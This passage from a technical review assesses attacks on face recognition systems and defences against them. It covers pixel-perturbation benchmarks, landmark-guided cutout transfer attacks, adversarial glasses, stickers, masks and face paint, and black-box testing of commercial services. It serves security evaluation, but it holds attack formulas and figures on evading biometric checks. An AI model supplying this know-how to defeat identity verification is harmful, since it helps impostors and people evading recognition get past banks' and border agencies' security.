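| PGD, CosFace | 9.7% | 84.0% | 28.5% |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 16.6% | 59.5% | 12.8% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 8.7% | 88.5% | 51.9% |

These models are too inaccurate for a bank or border agency to use. At the threshold that maximizes accuracy, they accept between one in fourteen and one in six strangers. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, even the best model rejects almost half of genuine users. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (Rosberg, Englund and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinarily trained ArcFace model accepted 95.0% of genuine LFW pairs at the same rate.

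The threshold also affects how robust a model appears. Kim and colleagues attacked the same models with newly generated faces meant to match a victim without looking like him. When they built these faces on another model and tried them on the first model in the table, 0.5% to 4% succeeded at the 0.1% threshold and 9% to 40% at the best-accuracy threshold, depending on the sex or race of the generated faces. A model that rejects most genuine photographs will also reject most fakes, so its low attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness.

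They also tested a model with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no pixel change below a certain size can alter a decision. It accepted 84.0% of genuine pairs at 0.1%, far more than the adversarially trained models did, though its network and training data were also different. But the certificate covers only small changes to an existing photograph. When the attackers could query this model for similarity scores, 76% to 91% of their generated faces fooled it, while none fooled the four models in the table.

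### Can fine-tuning avoid the cost?

In their 2025 survey, Kilany and Mahfouz also conclude that adversarial training makes CNN-based face models more robust but less accurate, because it distorts the embedding space. They give no figures for the loss of accuracy, and the two adversarial training papers in their comparison of defences tested handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, not faces. Kilany and Mahfouz suggest that TRADES can balance robustness and accuracy better. In RobFR, however, TRADES reached 91.0% accuracy, against 91.3% for ordinary adversarial training, and attacks needed only slightly larger changes to fool it (10.59 pixel values for dodging instead of 10.34). They also report that some later methods lose less accuracy, again without figures.

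Two studies from 2026 fine-tune a good face model instead of training one adversarially from the beginning. Both report almost no loss of accuracy, but neither shows that a model can resist pixel changes of 8/255 without becoming less accurate.

Rosberg and colleagues worked on de-identification systems, which replace a face in a picture with a synthetic one so that nobody can recognise the person. Many such systems use a face model to extract the original identity so that they can make the new face differ from it. If an attacker alters the picture so that the face model extracts the wrong identity, a face recognition system can still match the replacement to the original person.

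To defend against this, the team trained a copy of the system's ArcFace model to give an altered photograph the same embedding that the original model gives the unaltered one. The copy also had to stay close to the original on unaltered photographs. On LFW, at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the share of genuine pairs rejected went from 5.0% to 4.9%. On frames from the FaceForensics++ video collection, performance worsened only at a stricter setting. At one false acceptance in 100,000, the rejection rate rose from 10.9% to 16.7%.

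The defence was only moderately effective. For attacks built on CosFace, it reduced the share of replacement faces that matched the original person from 8.5% to 6.0%, at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. Rosberg and colleagues left testing against attackers who adapt to the new model for future work, so the real gain may be smaller. Blurring the image before the face model processes it helped more, but an attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the optimisation.

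Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, defend against edits to the face itself, such as slight changes to its age, pose or lighting. Their attack makes these edits with an image generator. They fine-tuned two networks on a mixture of unaltered photographs, edited photographs, and edited photographs with added pixel changes of up to 24/255. With the threshold set for 1% false acceptances, both networks accepted 99.5% of genuine LFW pairs after fine-tuning, up from 99.1%. The test had only 216 such pairs, so the improvement is one pair for each network.

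Against medium-sized edits by an attacker who knew the model fully, the share of genuine LFW pairs that the first network still accepted rose from 70.8% to 84.3%. On VGG-Face, a second dataset, it rose only from 59.6% to 65.4%. This is a real gain with little downside, but the attacks in the evaluation edit faces, and the pixel attack used in training took only two steps. The test also allowed 1% false acceptances, ten times the rate allowed in the test on which RobFR's models did so badly.

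### A defence that looks too good

Three of RobFR's defended models transform the image before passing it to an unmodified network. One compresses the image as a JPEG, one rounds its pixel values to fewer levels, and one randomly resizes it and pads its edges. All three keep LFW accuracy above 99%.

The first two defenses did little. JPEG compression raised the change needed for dodging to 2.77 pixel values under the basic iterative method, more than any undefended model needed. But under the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, dodging took changes of only 0.75 and 0.78 with the two defenses, within the undefended models' range of 0.54 to 0.85.

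Random resizing held up much better. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an ℓ2 change of 1.86 for dodging and 2.02 for impersonation, compared with 2.06 and 2.14 for the adversarially trained softmax model. Taken at face value, these results suggest that random resizing provides most of the ℓ2 robustness of adversarial training while keeping 99.4% accuracy.

But the resize changes on every run, so a gradient from one run points in a slightly wrong direction for the next. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws before each step. Yang and colleagues don't describe this averaging, and their formulas use a single gradient per step.

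One of their results suggests that noisy gradients did weaken the attack. The momentum iterative method adds each new gradient to a running total, which partly averages out noise. Under ℓ∞, it needed a larger change than the plain method on every undefended model but a smaller one against random resizing (4.25 instead of 4.56 for dodging). The pattern did not repeat under ℓ2, so this is only a hint. It is also unclear whether an attack had to succeed on repeated random draws or only once. Counting lucky draws would make the defence look weaker than it is. RobustBench keeps classifiers with random components off its leaderboard because of problems like these.

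### Is impersonation harder than dodging?

In Yang and colleagues' white-box tests, impersonation needed a smaller median change than dodging on every undefended model except FaceNet. This held for all seven combinations of attack and norm they tried, and it contradicts their claim on this point.

The thresholds explain much of this, since the models with looser thresholds are mostly the ones on which impersonation was relatively easy. Ranking the fifteen models by threshold and by how much more change dodging needed than impersonation gives a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation rises to 0.90 without one outlier, the IResNet50 model with the AM-Softmax loss. That model has the strictest threshold, yet impersonation was still much easier than dodging. How strict a threshold is depends on the distances a model produces, and this model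 may place strangers unusually close together.

Dodging may still be easier than impersonation in black-box attacks. Yang and colleagues could attack the Microsoft service only by transfer, and 76.7% of their dodging attempts succeeded, compared with 65.0% of their impersonation attempts. This may be because a dodging attacker can move the embedding in almost any direction, as long as it goes far enough, while an impersonator has to move it towards one particular person, and the direction that works on the surrogate model may be wrong for the target model. An impersonator who has the target model's gradients doesn't have this problem.

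### Architecture, loss or size?

Another of the benchmark's conclusions is that the choice of network affects robustness more than the choice of loss, and that larger networks are more robust. The eleven purpose-built models allow a partial check. Five use the IResNet50 network with different losses, and the other six use different networks with the same loss as one of those five. The table gives the range of median ℓ∞ changes in each group.

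| What varies | Models | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, with the CosFace loss | 7 | 1.17 to 1.78 | 0.77 to 1.09 |
| Loss, with IResNet50 | 5 | 1.41 to 1.78 | 0.92 to 1.41 |

The network makes more difference for dodging, while the loss makes more difference for impersonation. Because the loss also shifts the threshold, which trades one kind of robustness for the other, averaging the dodging and impersonation changes for each model gives a fairer comparison. The ranges are then 0.41 for the network and 0.37 for the loss, which is practically a tie.

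According to Yang and colleagues, AM-Softmax and the CosFace loss have the same formula. Yet dodging the two IResNet50 models trained with them took changes of 1.41 and 1.78, the lowest and highest values in the second row. The gap must come from something other than the formula, such as the size of the margin, other training settings or chance. Because each design was trained only once, readers can't tell how much of any difference in the table is due to the design.

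The evidence on size is even weaker. The two large networks trained with the CosFace loss were more robust than the five lightweight ones, but their designs also differ, and no design appears in two sizes. Among the lightweight networks, the smallest, MobileFace with 1.2 million weights, needed the largest change for dodging (1.44). The public SphereFace model, with 28 million weights, needed the smallest change of all fifteen models (1.06).

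Among the newer models in the study by Shapira and colleagues, robustness did not follow a simple rule about network size. Under medium-sized edits on LFW, MobileFace still accepted 75.0% of genuine pairs, compared with 70.8% for the far larger ResNet-152. A Swin Transformer, which uses the attention mechanism of language models instead of relying on convolutions, did best at 78.7%. The ranking was the same on VGG-Face, where MobileFace accepted 62.2%, ResNet-152 59.6% and the Swin Transformer 65.4%. The tests used a few hundred pairs, so differences of this size could be due to chance, and robustness to edits may not match robustness to pixel changes.

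Yang and colleagues also write that higher accuracy brought no benefit for robustness, but in their tables the more accurate models were generally harder to fool. The rank correlation between LFW accuracy and the size of the change needed was 0.84 for dodging attacks and 0.43 for impersonation. Accuracy, size and training all vary together across these models, so the correlations don't show that accuracy causes robustness. Their practical point still holds, because a change of less than two steps fooled even the best undefended model.

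### Landmark-guided cutout

Yang and colleagues also proposed a transfer attack designed for faces. They made heat maps of the areas that mattered most to each model's decision, and found that different face models rely on different parts of the same photograph. An attack built on one model, called the surrogate, tends to concentrate its changes on the area that model relies on most. If the surrogate relies on the eyes and the target model relies on the nose, most of those changes will have little effect on the target.

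Their answer is landmark-guided cutout, which hides parts of the face from the surrogate while the attack is running:

1. A landmark detector finds points around features such as the eyes, nose and mouth.
2. The attack picks four of these points at random and blacks out a square of 7 by 7 pixels around each, on a temporary copy of the image.
3. It computes the gradient of the embedding distance on this copy. The hidden pixels contribute nothing.
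4. It adds the gradient, scaled to a standard size, to the running total from earlier steps.
5. It moves the pixels of the full image by the sign of the total and projects them back into the budget.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat with newly chosen points, 100 times in the black-box tests. For dodging, the update is

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ + ∇D(Mₜ ⊙ xₜ, r) / ‖∇D(Mₜ ⊙ xₜ, r)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

where xₜ is the image after t steps, r the reference photograph and D the squared distance between embeddings. Mₜ is the mask, which is 0 inside the squares and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel. The running total is g, the step size is α, and P is the projection. The finished image contains no black squares.

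The squares cover less than 2% of a face image 112 pixels wide, but they cover the parts that face models use most. When a square hides the left eye from the surrogate, the attack has to move the embedding by changing pixels elsewhere. Over many steps, this spreads the perturbation across more of the features that an unknown model might use. A square placed at random often lands on a cheek or the background, where hiding pixels makes little difference.

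At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the method transferred better than FGSM, the basic iterative method and the momentum method. It also beat a version with one randomly placed square of the same total area. Using more or larger squares helped only up to a point, presumably because a surrogate model can't produce a useful gradient when too little of the face is visible.

*Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) reports a method that outperformed RobFR's strongest black-box attack in black-box tests on models that included MobileFace and ResNet50. RobFR's black-box success rates therefore understate what a current attacker could do.

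### Which surrogates work, and what they did to commercial services

In RobFR, attacks transferred best between networks of the same family and between models trained with similar margin losses. The lightweight models were easy to attack. Attacks made on FaceNet, which uses a different network and a triplet loss, transferred least well to other models.

Rosberg and colleagues found similar results with newer models, though they measured this indirectly, through their de-identification system, which used ArcFace as its face model. The table shows how often the replacement face still matched the original person at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, averaged over ten kinds of attack and six face models used to check for a match.

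| Surrogate | Replacement faces that matched |
|---|---|
| ArcFace itself (white-box) | 20.1% |
| ElasticFace | 8.9% |
| CosFace | 8.5% |
| AdaFace | 7.4% |
| MagFace | 4.3% |
| ImageNet classifier | 1.8% |
| FaceNet | 1.7% |
| No attack | 0.2% |

The more recent margin-based models AdaFace, MagFace and ElasticFace all worked far better as surrogates than FaceNet, which did no better than a network never trained to recognise faces. The threshold mattered about as much as the choice of surrogate. With CosFace, the share of matches fell from 8.5% to 1.4% at a threshold that limited the judges to one false acceptance in 100,000.

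Yang and colleagues built images with landmark-guided cutout on the four public models and submitted them to Microsoft's and Tencent's commercial services. The Microsoft success rates of 76.7% and 65.0% come from this test. Fewer attacks succeeded against Tencent's service, but the researchers still judged it too unreliable for security-critical use. Both services were accurate on unaltered LFW pairs, at 98.8% and 99.5%, so customers could not have detected the weakness from ordinary accuracy. A stricter matching threshold than the researchers used would have allowed fewer impersonations but more dodging.

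## What happens when the attacker uses glasses, stickers or masks, or knows only part of the system?

An attacker in front of a camera can wear patterned glasses, put stickers on her cheeks or cover half her face with a printed mask, but she can't adjust every pixel of the image by 8 steps in 255. These objects change the pixels they cover by any amount and leave the rest alone, so a model's robustness to small changes is weak evidence that it will resist them. In simulation, they fool nearly every undefended model that the attacker knows fully. They are less reliable against unknown models and on real faces, and most trials with real faces had too few participants to measure the success rate reliably.

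### Large changes in a small area

The eyeglass frames in the best-known attack cover about 6.5% of a face image. If their pattern changes every pixel value underneath by 127.5, half the available range, the average change over the whole image is 8.3, about the same as changing every value by 8. But the largest single change is 16 times as large as in the uniform case, and the ℓ2 norm is four times as large. A threat model for glasses therefore has to limit where the change happens rather than how large it is.

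The usual method is to multiply the perturbation by a grid of zeros and ones. For dodging, the attacker's problem becomes

maximise over δ: D(x + M ⊙ δ, r) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This is the earlier dodging formula with the grid M added. M is 1 where the object covers the face and 0 elsewhere. δ, which was the threshold in the earlier formula, is now the change to the image.

Tong and colleagues use versions of this formula throughout FACESEC. For PGD, M is 1 everywhere and ε is 8/255. For glasses and stickers, M is 1 only on the object and ε is 255/255, which allows any valid colour.

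Printing rules out very fine patterns. In the 2016 work that introduced adversarial eyeglasses, a digital attack on the whole face changed each pixel by 1.7 on average, while printing and scanning a pattern changed pixels by 22.9. Cloth is coarser than glossy paper, so FACESEC's simulated face mask has only 128 coloured cells. The mask's formula replaces δ with T(δ), where T stretches the cells over the lower half of the face.

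FACESEC uses physically realisable attacks, which are digital simulations of objects a person could wear. In a physical attack, a person wears the object in front of a camera. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, argue that the simulation is the harder test for a model, because a real attacker also has to cope with printing, lighting and viewing angle. This is plausible when all other conditions are equal, but they seldom were in the trials described below.

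### FACESEC's four dimensions

Tong and colleagues describe each attack by what it changes, what the attacker knows, what she wants and how many photographs share one pattern.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | PGD on the whole image; eyeglass frames; stickers on forehead and cheeks (about 20% of the image); face mask (about a quarter) |
| Knowledge | Nothing; training data; architecture; both |
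| Goal | Dodging; impersonation |
| Reach | One photograph, or a batch of 5, 10 or 20 |

The five systems tested were VGGFace, FaceNet, and ArcFace models with 18, 50 and 101 layers. The open-set dodging test used 100 frontal photographs from LFW, one per person. It compared each with a second photograph of the same person, at a threshold set for a 0.1% false acceptance rate. In the closed-set test, each system had to identify 100 people from its training data, again from one photograph each.

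Each rate in the study is a count out of 100, so a measured 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way at 95% confidence, and a measured 92% is compatible with a true rate between 85% and 96%. As in RobFR, the success rate includes photographs that the system would have got wrong without an attack.

### Architecture or training data?

When the attacker had full knowledge of a closed-set system, every type of dodging attack succeeded on at least 94% of photographs. An attacker with less knowledge had to build the pattern on surrogate models and rely on it transferring to the target system. The table shows how often the sticker attack succeeded.

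| Target | Knows nothing | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 5% | 6% | 47% | 98% |
| FaceNet | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 1% | 1% | 37% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 0% | 1% | 14% | 94% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 4% | 4% | 8% | 95% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training data. The difference is most extreme for FaceNet. For the largest ArcFace model, the difference between 4% and 8% is within sampling error. Across all five systems and four types of attack, knowing the architecture helped more in every case except PGD on the 50-layer ArcFace model (81% against 90%).

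The closed-set design probably exaggerates this result, though. An attacker who lacked the training data still had other photographs of the same 100 people, so the real training data could add little. Each closed-set system also started from a public pretrained model with the same architecture. If the surrogates did too, as the description implies, an attacker who supposedly knew only the architecture also had most of the target's starting weights.

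The open-set test gives a fairer comparison because Tong and colleagues trained a second FaceNet on different data. PGD images built on that model fooled the original FaceNet 94% of the time. Between ArcFace models, which shared training data but had different depths, only about half of the PGD images transferred. The conclusion about architecture therefore seems right for small changes. It doesn't extend to stickers, which mostly failed to transfer in either case, or to masks, which transferred about equally well in both.

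The low success rates for stickers may reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence. Using several surrogates and adding momentum raised PGD's success rate on the 50-layer ArcFace model from 35% to 90%. The same techniques added at most four percentage points for stickers, and Tong and colleagues leave improving the transfer of such attacks as an open problem.

Impersonation was much harder without full knowledge of the system. Against closed-set systems, worn objects made the system return the victim's name for at most 2% of photographs when the attacker didn't know the architecture, compared with 50% to 100% when the attacker had full knowledge. Against open-set systems, most black-box impersonation attempts with worn objects also succeeded less than 10% of the time.

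### Are open-set systems easier to fool?

Tong and colleagues also conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. Their main evidence comes from dodging attacks by an attacker with no knowledge of the target, for which they report open-set and closed-set results on two systems.

| Attack | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, open-set | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, open-set |
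|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
| Eyeglass frames | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

The claim that open-set systems are easier to fool holds for all three worn objects, but under PGD the closed-set systems were easier to fool. Sampling error can't easily explain this reversal. The gap is 28 points for FaceNet, with a margin of error of about 12 points. VGGFace's 14-point gap is less certain because its margin of error is about 13 points.

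The two tests also define success differently. Closed-set dodging succeeds only if the right person's score is no longer the highest of the 100. Open-set dodging succeeds once the similarity falls below a fixed threshold. A threshold set for 0.1% false acceptances may reject some partly covered faces regardless of the pattern on the object.

Testing a plain object as a control would show how much the pattern matters. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, simulated such a control on foreheads. A grey rectangle made 2.3% of genuine LFW pairs fail on ArcFace, 15.9% on FaceNet and 29.4% on SphereFace. An unoptimised piece of somebody else's forehead made 68.2% fail on FaceNet. Tong and colleagues report no such control, and some of their open-set success probably comes from simply covering the face.

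### One pattern for many faces

A universal attack uses one pattern for several people. FACESEC looks for the pattern that works best on the most difficult face in a batch of N:

maximise over δ: the minimum over i = 1, …, N of D(xᵢ + M ⊙ δ, rᵢ)

The closed-set version uses the classification loss in place of the distance. With 20 faces per pattern and full knowledge of the system, it gave these success rates for dodging:

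| Target | PGD | Eyeglass frames | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 15% | 23% | 9% | 56% |
| FaceNet | 21% | 62% | 61% | 91% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 8% | 8% | 0% | 67% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 5% | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 3% | 2% | 0% | 67% |

Masks were clearly the strongest shared object, but the 91% for FaceNet comes from only five patterns, since 100 photographs make five batches of 20. The benchmark also tested each pattern on the same 20 photographs used to compute it, so the result doesn't show that a new person could put on the mask and escape recognition. The mask results for the smallest and largest ArcFace models are identical at all four batch sizes, which may be a copying error.

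*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), by the team behind the 2016 eyeglasses, tested patterns on people whose photographs were not used in the design. Ten patterns were designed using photographs of 100 people, and 92% to 94% of the other people could avoid recognition with at least one of the ten. This test was also digital, and the two systems could recognize only 143 people.

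Universal attacks were usually more successful on FACESEC's open-set systems, where a mask shared by 20 faces worked on 92% to 100% of them. A few of the reported results look wrong, however. The success rate of stickers against the 50-layer ArcFace model fell from 100% with ten faces to 0% with twenty, while it stayed above 95% against the 18- and 101-layer models. A failed optimisation or a misprint seems a more likely explanation for the 0% than sudden robustness.

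### Training against rectangles

Ordinary adversarial training protects poorly against objects the attacker wears. Wu and colleagues tested it on a VGGFace model that recognised ten people, using the 2016 eyeglass attack. The most robust version classified fewer than 70% of unaltered photographs correctly, and fewer than 40% under a strong attack. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer, did worse, with accuracy often falling to nearly zero.

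Their alternative, Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), is adversarial training with a different inner attack. The attack slides a grey rectangle, covering about 10% of the image, over the face to find the position that raises the loss most. It then uses PGD to fill the rectangle at that position with an adversarial pattern. The model trains on the resulting images. The training needs no information about the shape of any particular object.

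The next table shows accuracy when Wu and colleagues placed an adversarial square patch at random positions on the photographs. For the adversarial training row, they raised the ℓ∞ budget in stages to 16/255.

| Share of image covered | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial training | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
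| DOA | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |

Training against small changes made the model do worse than the undefended one on patches of 5% and 10%. DOA worked very well up to 15% without reducing ordinary accuracy, although telling ten people apart is an easy task. Its accuracy collapsed between 20% and 25%.

When Tong and colleagues retrained all five closed-set FACESEC systems with DOA, face mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of them. These masks cover about a quarter of the image, the level of coverage at which DOA's accuracy had collapsed in the earlier test. After retraining, VGGFace resisted glasses and stickers on more than 70% of photographs but remained very vulnerable to masks.

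Size can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern reversed on FaceNet, where DOA reduced the success rate of mask attacks from 100% to 24% but helped considerably less against glasses and stickers. Training with larger rectangles would be an obvious next test, but neither study reports one. Two of DOA's three inventors also worked on FACESEC, the study that revealed these limits.

### In front of a camera

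Trials with real people are small. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven studies of worn attacks on face recognition or person detection. Six had between one and ten participants, and the seventh didn't give a number. Participants were often the researchers or their friends and colleagues, and none of the studies discussed consent procedures.

In the largest trial here, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted patterns on the faces of 20 people and took 1,120 photographs. The table compares the attacks' success in simulation and in front of a camera for this and earlier trials. The measures differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

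| Attack | Participants | Conditions | In simulation | In front of a camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 eyeglasses, retested in 2018 | 3 | Indoors, moving head | Dodging 100%, impersonation 88–100% | Dodging 67%, impersonation 31% |
| 2018 eyeglasses | 3 | Indoors, moving head | Dodging 100%, impersonation 88–100% | Dodging 97%, impersonation 68% |
| 2025 forehead patch, on ArcFace | 10 | Indoors and in daylight, walking | Dodging 69–81% | Dodging 63–72% |
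| 2026 face paint, average of ten models | 20 | Constant light, five poses | Dodging 74% | Dodging 20% |

The attack worked better in the original 2016 trial than in the retest. The trial's three participants stood in a room without exterior windows and made only slight head movements. Dodging succeeded on 80% to 100% of their photographs and impersonation on 16% to 100%, depending on the person, the target and the model.

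In the 2018 retest, the older method averaged 67% for dodging, but this figure depended heavily on the choice of participants. The method scored about 95% for two people and 9% for the third, so one different volunteer could have moved the average by tens of points.

The impersonation averages also overstate the attacker's success. When an attempt with the newer glasses failed, the researchers sometimes picked another victim at random. They tried 22 victims, but the 68% average covers only the last one tried for each of the twelve combinations of participant and model. It also counts a frame as a success whenever the victim's score was the highest. If that score must also exceed the system's confidence threshold, the average falls to about 37%.

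The effect of head angle varied by model. On the VGG networks, turning or tilting the head 10 degrees away from the camera roughly halved the odds of success. On the OpenFace networks, a 10-degree tilt up or down tripled the odds. Lighting had no significant effect between about 110 lux (a dim corridor) and 850 lux (a bright shop), as long as the attack was designed to account for it. For one participant, leaving lighting out of the design reduced average dodging success from 88% to 40%.

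Kaznacheev and colleagues filmed ten people for 60 seconds indoors and 60 seconds outdoors as they walked towards the camera and moved their heads by up to 15 degrees. Their forehead patch fooled ArcFace on 63% to 67% of frames indoors and 66% to 72% outdoors. On FaceNet, which they had not used to design the patch, it succeeded on 92% to 99% of frames, compared with 86% to 87% in simulation.

The higher figures on real faces don't necessarily mean that the patch worked better there, because the simulation counted genuine pairs that fell below a verification threshold, while the trial counted frames that matched the wrong person in a large database. Kaznacheev and colleagues also don't report how often the models misidentified the same ten people without a patch. Someone else's forehead was enough to defeat FaceNet in most simulated pairs, so FaceNet's near-total failure on camera is weak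 evidence that this particular pattern was effective.

The face-paint trial included controls that the forehead trial lacked. Without paint, the ten models recognised 99.5% of genuine pairs on average. This fell to 94.9% with a random pattern and to 80.2% with the best optimised pattern. About a quarter of the drop with the optimised pattern therefore came from simply wearing paint.

In the simulation, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to add the same pattern to LFW photographs, and accuracy averaged only 26%. The gap between simulated and real paint was even larger for some models, such as the largest convolutional network, which recognised 12% of the generated faces and 95% of the real ones. Some of this gap must come from the test with real paint being easier, rather than from the paint itself. The real photographs were sharp, evenly lit and all taken on the same day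 for each person, while the generated images came from varied snapshots. The thresholds were also set using the participants' unpainted photographs.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest using the simulation to rank patterns, even though it overestimates their effect. The ranking did hold for the three patterns they painted on people, but the best pattern led the second by 43 points in simulation and by less than three on real faces. The simulation may therefore be unable to rank two patterns whose effects are similar.

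Several participants also reported that Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones while they wore an optimised pattern, though Borsukiewicz and colleagues don't say how many. They think a strict matching threshold may be the reason, which is plausible because strict thresholds make dodging easier.

### How presentation attack testing differs

Companies that sell face recognition usually test for worn and printed fakes under a different framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3. The standard defines a presentation attack as any attempt to interfere with a biometric system through what someone shows to its sensor. It calls the object shown a presentation attack instrument, and groups instruments made in the same way from the same materials into a species, such as photographs printed on matt paper.

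Adversarial glasses fall under this definition. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists them with 3D masks as presentation attack instruments, but places its own attack outside the standard. Kilany and Mahfouz likewise classify eyeglasses as spoofing and treat adversarial perturbations as a separate category. Researchers who study spoofing and those who study adversarial perturbations may therefore test the same glasses differently.

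The standard's main measures concern the detector that decides whether a presentation is genuine. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks that the detector classifies as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. Testers calculate the first rate separately for each species, or type, of attack because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a detector misses none of 100 printed photographs, 2 of 100 video replays and 40 of 100 silicone masks, the average is 14%, but an attacker with a silicone mask has a 40% chance of getting past the detector.

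For a complete system, testers also measure the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which is how often an impostor's attack gets past both the detector and the face matcher. The standard has separate measures for people who want to avoid recognition. *Ghost Attack* (2026), which mixes faces optically in front of the camera, reports IAPAR. It measured the ambient light at 1,576 nits and varied the strength of the mixture, and the attack had some success against every model tested.

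Such a test includes the real camera, lighting and detector, all of which FACESEC leaves out. But it has no perturbation budget and doesn't search for the most damaging pattern, so the result applies to the instruments the testers have. In the face-paint trial, the random pattern caused about 5% of genuine comparisons to fail, and the optimised pattern about 20%. A laboratory that treated painted faces as one species and tested only random patterns would have missed most of the effect.

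A detector trained on ordinary fakes may also miss adversarial ones. Many detectors check for the flat surface of a photograph or screen, but a face with patterned glasses still has its natural depth. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022), in which five volunteers wore 3D-printed glasses, gives this as a reason such attacks tend to pass a commercial liveness check. A low error rate on photographs, replays and masks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch optimised glasses, unless the tests included them.

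## Can a deployed face recognition system be tested without seeing inside it?

Testers can show that a face recognition system is vulnerable without seeing inside it, but they can seldom show that it is robust. A bank that rents such a system can usually submit two photographs and receive a similarity score or a yes-or-no answer. It can't see the network's weights, and it may not know how the system crops a face. If an attack works under these conditions, the system is vulnerable. If the attack fails, the network may be robust, or the tester may have built the attack for the wrong network or the wrong crop. One attack on Amazon's service succeeded on almost no targets when the researchers couldn't query the service, but on over 90% after 100 comparisons per target.

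### Three kinds of test

A transfer attack only requires the tester to submit each altered photograph to the system once, as Yang and colleagues did with Microsoft's and Tencent's services. The result depends heavily on how closely the surrogate models used to alter the photographs resemble the hidden network.

A query attack instead uses the system's answers to improve the image step by step. Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper on generated faces divides these attacks into score-based and decision-based. A score shows whether a small change helped even when the decision stays the same, so a tester who receives only decisions learns less from each query. Both kinds can require a very large number of queries. If an attack takes 5,000 comparisons per photograph, testing 200 photographs takes a million. A service may also detect and block a long series of similar images, which is useful protection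 but leaves the tester with no information about the network.

The third option is a fixed set of altered images prepared in advance. The tester runs the system on them once, as in an ordinary accuracy test.

| Test | Access needed | Main cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | Decisions | Building attacks on surrogates | Attacks from these surrogates fail |
| Query attack | Scores, or many more decisions | Queries to the system | This search fails within its query limit |
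| Fixed set | Decisions | Preparing the set, once for all systems | The system resists these particular images |

If an attack fails on all 300 photographs tested, the tester can be 95% confident that it would work on fewer than 1% of similar photographs. That figure doesn't apply to any other attack.

### The right network and the wrong crop

An attacker who knows the network exactly can still fail because of how the system preprocesses photographs. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured this effect by using the same ArcFace model for the attack and the target system and changing only the preprocessing. They tried seven face detectors, which choose where to crop, and four methods of resizing the crop. They tested three dodging attacks on 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 celebrities.

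When the attack and the target system used the same detector, the attacks succeeded on 99% to 100% of photographs. With different detectors, the success rate fell as low as 22%. The table shows some of the results for LowKey, a privacy tool, with a budget of 8/255.

| Detector the attacker assumed | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses Dlib | System uses CenterFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
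| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 94% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 83% |
| CenterFace | 58% | 22% | 80% | 100% |

A tester who assumed that the system used CenterFace to detect faces, when it actually used OpenCV, would have measured 78% robustness for a network with practically none. Mistaking MTCNN, YOLOv8 or RetinaFace for one another would hardly matter. The three crop faces in similar ways, and attacks built for one of them worked on at least 98% of photographs with the other two.

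The crop matters because it is resized to fit the network's fixed input size. If the input is 112 pixels wide, each input pixel covers about 3.6 original pixels for a 400-pixel crop and about 4.3 for a 480-pixel crop. Ten input pixels from a shared left edge, the two pixel grids are about 7 original pixels apart, so a fine pattern fitted to one won't line up with the other. Changing the crop also changes which parts of the face the network gives weight to, as Croft and colleagues saw in heat maps.

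The resizing method had little effect when Croft and colleagues kept the crop fixed and changed how neighbouring pixels were blended. Parlayıcı and colleagues attributed most of their drop in attack success to resampling, but they moved the sampling grid, so the two findings need not conflict. A new detector also moves the grid, so resampling may explain much of the detector effect.

The one exception was the momentum attack with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels instead of blending them. The altered photographs kept a cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.99 with the originals, while the same attack with the other resizing methods pushed the similarity below zero. The nearest-neighbour version failed even against a system that also used nearest-neighbour resizing, so the optimisation itself may have gone wrong. Croft and colleagues don't discuss this case, which doesn't fit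 their statement that resizing left success rates unaffected.

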